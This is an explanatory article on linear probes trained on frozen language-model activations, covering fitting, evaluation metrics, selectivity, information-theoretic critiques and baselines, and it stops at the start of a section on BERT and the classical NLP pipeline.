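# Linear probes on frozen language models as diagnostic baselines and as detectors

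## What a linear probe on a frozen model is

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression model that takes the internal activations of a larger neural network as input. The larger network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Researchers use probes on language models to find out what information the activations contain, to judge how much a model improves with further training, and to build detectors for particular kinds of input that need little compute. A probe for a yes-or-no question on the smaller version of Google's BERT language model has 769 parameters, compared with the model's 110 million.

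### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates every token's vector, partly through attention, which mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens. The vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer is an *activation*. In most current models, each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore defines the activation as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers up to that point have added. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 240 activations.

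Models acquire their weights in *pretraining*, a long first phase of learning from unlabelled text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens in each text, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals. BERT is an *encoder*, which means that attention runs in both directions and any token's activation can carry information from the whole sentence. OpenAI's GPT models are *decoders*, which learn to predict the next token. Their attention runs only backwards, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire text.

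*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on labelled examples of a task. In the procedure of Devlin and colleagues, the user adds one output layer and updates it together with all of the model's weights. *Freezing* keeps the model's weights fixed, so that only the added classifier learns. The classifier therefore has to use the pretrained model's activations as they are, whereas fine-tuning could have adapted them to the task.

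Frozen activations sometimes work nearly as well as fine-tuning. On a task of marking names in news text, Devlin and colleagues got an F1 score (defined below) of 96.4 out of 100 by fine-tuning the smaller BERT and 96.1 by using its frozen activations. But they fed the frozen activations into a two-layer recurrent network, which is far more flexible than a linear probe, so the small gap is weak evidence of how well a linear probe would do.

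### Building a probe

Training a linear probe starts with labelled texts. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether grammaticality is *linearly decodable*, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from an activation, even if the model doesn't use it. They sampled 50,000 sentences from existing text collections as grammatical examples, then made ungrammatical ones by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens in copies of those sentences.

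**Choosing a layer.** The final layer is often not the best one to probe. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison over 32 tasks in which intermediate layers often beat it. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on every layer and kept the layer that did best on a development set (data held out for such choices). Sadeghi and Becker instead fixed a layer a little under halfway up before they began. When they later tested ten depths, that layer's average score was within 0.004 of the best layer's in all three of their models. A third option is to use every layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes 31 separate probes on one Llama model, with a second classifier that combines their scores.

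The researcher runs each text through the frozen model once and saves the activations. This step takes the most compute. The researcher can then fit hundreds of probes to the saved activations without running the model again.

**Pooling over tokens.** A text has many tokens, but the probe needs one vector or one score. *Pooling* is the reduction from many to one. With a decoder the simplest choice is the last token, although nothing in pretraining teaches a decoder to summarise a text there. BERT puts a special classification token at the front of every input, but Devlin and colleagues warn that its vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, which makes it a doubtful choice for a frozen probe. Mean pooling averages the activations of all tokens. Learned attention lets the training data decide which tokens count. In its basic form, with $h_j$ for the activation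 of token $j$ and two learned vectors $q$ and $v$, the score is

$$f=\sum_j a_j\,(v\cdot h_j),\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q\cdot h_k)}$$

The weights $a_j$ depend on the activations, so an attention probe is not strictly linear, though the literature usually treats it alongside linear ones.

No pooling rule is always best. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, compared mean, last-token and attention pooling on two small Gemma models from Google. Mean pooling generally beat last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention pooling mostly matched the better of the two.

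**Fitting.** For a yes-or-no label the standard method is logistic regression. It turns the pooled activation $h$ into a probability:

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is a constant, which is where BERT's 768 + 1 comes from. The quantity $w\cdot h+b$ is the probe's score. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

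$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

over $N$ training examples, where $y_i$ is the true label (1 or 0) and $p_i$ the predicted probability. The first part grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part penalises large weights, and it does more than tidy up.

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the penalty is needed. Activations have thousands of dimensions and labelled sets are often small, so a flat boundary can often separate the training examples by label without error. Scaling up the weights then keeps lowering the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Adding the penalty ensures that a finite best solution exists. Across 36 pairings of model and dataset, tuning the penalty's strength $\alpha$ instead of using a preset value raised accuracy at the best layer by about 3 percentage points on average.

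When the target is a number, ridge regression takes the place of logistic regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it to predict the coordinates of places, and the dates of events, from the activations that Llama-2 models computed for their names. With the activations stacked as rows of a matrix $A$ and the true values in $Y$, the weights are

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \lVert Y-AW\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

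where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ plays the part of $\alpha$. One matrix calculation gives the answer. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. On the largest Llama-2 model it was 0.91 for places around the world and only 0.36 for places within New York City.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training set, so only its score on held-out data counts. Gao and colleagues trained on 64% of their examples, used 16% to choose the penalty and the layer, and tested on the remaining 20%. They rescaled each dimension of the activations using averages from the training portion alone, because averages that included test examples would leak information about them. Wang and colleagues set a harder test by scoring their probe on separate benchmarks of grammatical judgements, even though the only damage in its training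 data was random.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that even a clean held-out score depends as much on the choice of probe and probing dataset as on the model. Some researchers therefore add a control task with arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had two dimensions instead of thousands, and a company wanted to pick out complaints among customer messages. Suppose fitting the probe gave the weights $w=(2,-1)$ and the constant $b=-1$. A message with activation $(x_1,x_2)$ then scores $2x_1-x_2-1$. The threshold is 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Here are ten invented held-out messages, four of them complaints.

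| Message | Complaint? | Activation | Score | Flagged at 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | yes |
| B | yes | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | yes |
| C | yes | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | yes |
| D | yes | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | no (missed) |
| E | no | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | yes (false alarm) |
| F | no | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 | no |
| G | no | (0.0, 0.5) | −1.5 | no |
| H | no | (0.5, 2.0) | −2.0 | no |
| I | no | (0.0, 1.5) | −2.5 | no |
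| J | no | (−0.5, 1.0) | −3.0 | no |

*Accuracy* is the share of all messages that the probe labels correctly, here 8 of 10. The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of complaints that it flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are complaints, again 3 of 4. *F1* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.75 here. Papers often multiply it by 100.

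All of these numbers change with the threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 positive-negative pairs. Complaints C and D each score below message E, and the other 22 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

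| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50% | 0% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 75% | 17% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| −0.75 | 100% | 17% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Each row is a different *operating point*, the pair of true-positive and false-positive rates that a detector has at its chosen threshold. Accuracy is the same in the top two rows even though one setting misses twice as many complaints as the other. Accuracy is even less informative when positives are rare. If one message in a hundred were a complaint, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

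Wang and colleagues preferred AUROC for single sentences partly because some of their benchmarks had unequal classes. They also wanted to compare the probe with the probability the model assigns to a sentence, which has no natural cut-off. On Swedish sentences, a probe trained only on English activations from one Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the sentence probabilities.

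### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces the approach to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition networks. It compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and it kept the probes' training from affecting the network. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

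That result is possible even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible information is, and a low score does not prove that the information is absent.

"Diagnostic classifiers" appeared at about the same time as linear probes, though they are often described as a forerunner. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) presented them in *Diagnostic Classifiers* at a workshop in December 2016, two months after Alain and Bengio's paper first came out. They trained small recurrent networks on arithmetic spelled out in words, such as "five minus (two plus three)", and fitted a linear model to predict, at every word, the intermediate result that a given way of solving the sum would require. The results for keeping a running total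 were much easier to predict than those for solving each bracket separately, which suggested that the networks did something close to keeping a running total. The researchers kept the classifier linear so that it would read out information already in the network rather than do the arithmetic itself.

### What a probe score is for

To find out which layers contain particular information, a researcher trains the same kind of probe on each layer and compares the scores. Only the differences between layers matter, and the researcher doesn't need to set a threshold. The label may apply to a whole text or to part of it. In edge probing, a format that became important for BERT, the probe labels one or two spans of text using only their activations.

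The *fine-tuning gain* is the fine-tuned model's score minus the frozen probe's score on the same test data. If the probe reaches 90% and the fine-tuned model 92%, most of what the task needs was linearly decodable before fine-tuning. The frozen probe's score serves as a *diagnostic anchor*, a fixed reference point. A carelessly built probe would make the gain look larger than it is.

Flagging inputs is a different task because the probe must support a decision about each text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes for Google's Gemini models, where a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard against misuse. The probe's error rates at that threshold (its operating point) matter more than its AUROC, and they must stay acceptable under *distribution shift*, when the inputs in use differ from the probe's training data.

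## What a probe's accuracy shows about a representation

People tend to draw one of three conclusions from a high probe score. The weakest is *presence*, meaning that the activations contain the information in some form. *Linear decodability* is stronger and means that a linear probe can recover the information. *Use* means that the model relies on the information to produce its output. A good held-out score from a linear probe establishes linear decodability, and therefore presence, but not use.

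A representation can contain information that a linear probe can't decode. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything in the plain text, since enough computation would decrypt it, but an ordinary classifier trained on the encrypted version would do little better than guess. For a simpler example, suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when the numbers differ. The pair determines the label, but no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the best logistic regression gives every example a probability of one half. If the next layer adds the product $x_1x_2$ as a third number, the label equals $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, and a linear probe on that layer gets every example right.

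A linear probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. A linear probe on BERT's final layer can detect whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed from the activations all the information about phrase beginnings that such probes could find. BERT then predicted words very slightly better than before.

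A low score does not prove that the model ignores the information a linear probe tests for. The layers above the probe are nonlinear, so the model could use information that the probe misses.

### What the probe learns by itself

A probe could learn much of a task from its training labels and need the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to measure this. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which each word of a newspaper sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "run" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. A probe that has done so will still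 score well on held-out sentences, because most of their words also appear in the training set.

*Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. It has a bottom layer of word vectors that ignore context and two recurrent layers above that mix context in. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers between the activation and the label. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

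| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the linear probe and the large multilayer probe differ in accuracy by only a tenth of a point. But the multilayer probe also learned 93% of a set of meaningless labels, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, since it has about 46,000 weights (1,024 numbers per activation times 45 tags). Shrinking either probe reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. The usual remedy is dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of a network during training, but it did not help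 the multilayer probe.

Selectivity can change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part-of-speech tagging was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes on that layer use it to predict the tag. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

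On harder tasks, high selectivity comes with lower accuracy. In a task that required finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) got 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3%, but it did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Some of the three-point gain may reflect information about sentence structure that ELMo holds in nonlinear form. The control score is not enough to tell, because it measures what a probe could memorise, not how it solved the real task.

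Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because a random tag is still a function of the word and activations usually encode the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts labels from a language model through prompts. The method got 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

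The control also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will correct a direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by identifying an activation's position. The paper's control probes are therefore trained on real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

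A selective probe has not simply memorised words, but it may still be detecting another property that tends to accompany the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the labelled property.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole search for a probe that is simple enough. If probing asks how much information the activations hold about a label, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information. Let $T$ be the label and $R$ the activation. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits it takes to state the label, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the number it still takes once the activation is known. The mutual information is the difference:

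$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly. But a probe $q$ has an expected log loss, $H_q(T\mid R)$, which can never fall below it. That gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\ \geq\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound on the information in the activations, so a researcher should always use the most accurate one available, however complex. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding that information.

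The argument then turns on probing itself. Activations are a fixed function $f$ of the input sentence $S$. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on $S$ can increase its information about $T$. If two different sentences never produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, then $f$ has an inverse, and

$$I(T;S)\ \geq\ I(T;f(S))\ \geq\ I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

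The two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so the middle term must equal them too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. The proof does not depend on training, so it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as different sentences produce different activations.

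What a researcher can measure, Pimentel and colleagues suggest, is how much context adds. They define a control function $c$ that replaces each activation with a vector for the word alone, and a gain:

$$\mathcal G=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R)$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimates how much more information about grammatical labels multilingual BERT contains than fastText, a set of context-free word vectors. It uses multilayer probes and covers eleven languages. English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on fastText left 0.39 bits unexplained and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. On part-of-speech tags, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all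 eleven, but by at most 12%.

In the other six languages the part-of-speech gain was negative, which is impossible in theory because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, with which their probes learned more easily from fastText than from BERT. If so, the figures reflect both how much information there is and how easily a probe can extract it, and the proof does not cover ease. They accept this, and call for a rigorous measure of *ease of extraction* to replace arguments about the size of probes.

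### Measuring ease of extraction

Two papers from the preceding two months had already proposed such measures. Xu and colleagues limit the observer. They choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define entropy and information relative to it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

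The first line is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the family $\mathcal V$ can reach. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no input. *Usable information* is how much the lowest loss falls when predictors in the family are given the input. When $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed error variance, it equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target, so the usual score for a regression probe is already a measure of usable information.

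Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so a layer can increase it. In the example with two numbers, the activation has 1 bit of mutual information with the label both before and after the layer that adds the product, but the information usable by a linear probe rises from 0 bits to 1 bit. This answers the objection for linear probes, because training can greatly change what they can extract.

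Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label. A good probe shortens the message, but the total also includes the bits needed to communicate the probe itself.

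One way to count it is the *online code*. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model. Both sides train the same probe on that block, the sender uses the probe to compress the next block, and both retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

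where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples gives a short code. The *variational code* charges for the weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after fitting. The first term, the divergence between them, is the length of the probe's description.

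Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large probe of two hidden layers, the type with low selectivity:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
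| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

The probe was more accurate on meaningless tags than on real ones when it used the context-free vectors, yet the meaningless tags needed a much longer code. Of the ten probe sizes tested on that layer, eight gave higher accuracy on the meaningless tags, but the description length (the length of the code) was always greater for those tags. The accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers also changed with the random seed, while their description lengths were clearly different.

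Both measures of how easily information can be extracted still depend on the choice of probe. Usable information depends on the family $\mathcal V$, and description length depends on the probe's form and on the training procedure or the prior $\alpha$.

### Removing a property and watching behaviour

None of these measures shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. For that, someone has to change the activations and see what the model does. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier for a property and then deleted the direction it relied on. For a single weight vector $w$, the deletion is

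$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

"Amnesic Probing" removes the part of each activation that lies along a linear classifier's weight vector $w$. For every edited activation $h'$, $w\cdot h'$ is zero, so that classifier can no longer detect the property. A new classifier may find the property along another direction, so the paper repeats the process until the latest classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label. It then passes the edited activations from BERT's final layer to the model's word-prediction step, which was right 94% of the time before the edits. As a control, it removes the same number of random directions.

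| Property | Directions deleted (of 768) | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
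| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses information a probe can find concerns parts of speech. Deleting 264 random directions lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 4 points, while deleting the 264 that carried coarse part-of-speech information lowered it by 32. The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is much weaker than the drop to 7% suggests, because deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it, but with only six properties, this result rules out little. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can find information the model doesn't need, since a probe finds them easily and BERT's last step works without them.

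In this set-up BERT could see the word it had to predict, which makes the task mostly one of copying. When the researchers hid the word, BERT got 57% right, and deleting coarse part-of-speech information brought that down to 33%. Function words suffered most. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Deleting phrase endings now cost 1.5 points, against 0.4 for random deletion. Phrase boundaries mattered more when the researchers deleted them from middle layers. Use is therefore a claim about a particular layer and a particular task, and a property that is idle at the top of a network may have done its work lower down. (Elazar and colleagues also turned the method on the claim that BERT's layers repeat the stages of a classical language pipeline.)

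Deleting a property from a representation is an imperfect test of whether the model uses it. The deletion removes only what linear classifiers can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property that the researchers had removed, so some of it must have survived in another form. The model may therefore use a property even when deleting it has no effect. The deleted directions may also carry other properties that correlate with the target, so any harm to the model's performance may come from losing those. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) alters the encoded information rather than erasing it. If the model's output then shifts as expected from the altered property, general damage becomes a less likely explanation.

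Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could detect a property that a network's training task did not require. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on about 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help, and others on equally many ordinary pairs. A probe with one hidden layer then predicted tense from each network's sentence vectors. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

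Much of that accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy on a similar network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and again it made little difference whether the training data varied in tense. The automatic rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the original tense labels only 89% of the time, so the supposedly past-tense training data probably still varied somewhat in tense. To avoid this problem, the researchers used an artificial task in which networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

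The result applies only partly to pretrained language models. For a network that compares first letters, it is obvious which properties the task does not require, but almost any property of a text might help a language model predict some word.

### Do syntax probes predict grammatical behaviour?

If probes measured the knowledge a model relies on, models with better probe scores should make fewer mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this for grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), using 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters.

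They trained three kinds of syntax probe on newspaper sentences with known grammatical structure. The best known, the structural probe, learns a linear map $B$ under which the squared distance between two words' activations matches $d_{ij}$, the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. It minimises

$$\Big|\,d_{ij}-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert_2^2\,\Big|$$

averaged over pairs of words. The second probe is a variant with a differently constrained map, and the third picks out the word on which each word depends. For behaviour they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes an item when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score.

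| Syntax probe | Slope | *p*-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Structural, constrained map | 0.127 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 1.00 | −0.03 |

Adjusted $R^2$ is $R^2$ with a correction that can make it negative. None of the probes explained more than about 5% of the variation. Only one of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena showed a significant link, which was agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. The two structural probes explained 27% and 36% of the variation there. But a single correlation is not very persuasive, because a control probe that captured only word meaning also significantly predicted scores on irregular word forms, a grammatical task that word meaning should not predict.

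Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. For four difficult sets of items, they identified a link in the grammatical tree that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model got the item right only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses agree.

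The study shows that a syntax probe's score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar. With only 32 models, though, it could easily have missed a modest relationship between probe scores and behaviour, and the two structural slopes are positive. It also didn't alter any activations, so it doesn't show that models don't use the structure that probes find.

### Predicting the activations from the features

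A further weakness of probe scores is that they are hard to compare across properties. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a linear probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average over speakers) at its best layer, and the speech sound with 70.3%. That doesn't mean the speaker's identity accounts for more of the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their *encoding probe* is a ridge regression that takes known features of the input and predicts the model's activations. Its error is the unexplained variance:

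$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2$$

They fit the regression with all features, then again without one group. The increase in unexplained variance is what that group contributes beyond the others.

A linear probe can decode a property that explains very little of a representation's variance. In wav2vec2, leaving out acoustic features or speech sounds raised the error more than leaving out the speaker at every layer. After fine-tuning for speaker identification, the pattern reversed in the upper layers. Speech sounds then explained almost none of the variance in those layers' activations, but a linear probe could still recover them well above the baseline.

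The researchers also tested whether grammatical features contribute anything once the words are accounted for. They used fastText vectors for the words and automatic annotations for the grammar, with about 180,000 examples for BERT. Leaving out the grammar raised the error, though always less than leaving out the words did. The researchers conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what lexical features explain.

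That conclusion depends on how well the fastText vectors represent the words. A linear classifier on the same vectors got only 63% of part-of-speech tags right, whereas Voita and Titov's probe got 94% from ELMo's context-free vectors. The texts, tags and probes differ, but the gap suggests that some of the apparent contribution of grammar is information about individual words that a linear model could not extract from fastText. The size of a feature group also affects its measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the words kept only 57% of their measured contribution to wav2vec2. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe does not intervene on the model, so a feature that explains much of the variance may still play no part in the model's output.

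### The baselines a probe result needs

A probe accuracy of 97%, reported alone, could come from the pretrained model, the input words, the architecture or the probe itself. Four baselines help distinguish these sources.

A *control task* shows how much the probe can memorise. *Non-contextual embeddings*, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, show how far word identity goes without context. A *random-weight model* has the same architecture as the pretrained one but no training, so it mixes in context blindly. Voita and Titov ran the last two on a set of edge-probing tasks with ELMo, using multilayer probes. These are the accuracies:

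| Task | Non-contextual vectors | Random weights, first contextual layer | Trained, first contextual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Type of name | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
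| Relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

For dependency labels, ELMo's context layers add 13 points over its word vectors alone, but 9 of those points remain when the layers' weights are random. For phrase types, nearly all of the improvement comes from training. The trained model's scores alone don't show this difference. Both models use ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison measures only what the layers above them learned, not everything pretraining contributed.

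The remaining baseline is a *text-only classifier*, which learns the same labels from the text without any activations. Pimentel and colleagues describe one with no learned weights, which gives each word the tag it had in the training set and gives the most common tag to words that did not occur there. For word-by-word control labels, no classifier can do better. Shen and colleagues' fastText classifiers are close to this type of baseline, since their vectors depend only on the words. They recovered many part-of-speech tags but explained just 3% of the variation in how deep a word sits in its grammatical tree, so a probe that predicts depth well must be using more than the individual word. If a text-only classifier matches the probe, there is little reason to attribute the probe's accuracy to the model's activations. This comparison matters most for a detector that is supposed to read a model's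 internal state but may only be picking up cues in the text.

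## The argument that BERT recovers the stages of the language-processing pipeline

Comparing probes across a model's layers shows where a particular kind of information becomes available. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick made this comparison for eight tasks and concluded that BERT represents the steps of traditional natural language processing (NLP) in their traditional order. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogies in Llama 3 models, cites this claim as background for its own layer-by-layer probes.

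### The classical pipeline

Older language-processing systems typically analysed text in stages, each using the output of earlier ones. The table shows how these stages analyse the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." The sentence and most of its labels come from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019).

| Stage | What the system works out | Example |
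|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | The grammatical class of each word | "brand" is a singular noun |
| Parsing (constituents) | Which words form phrases | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
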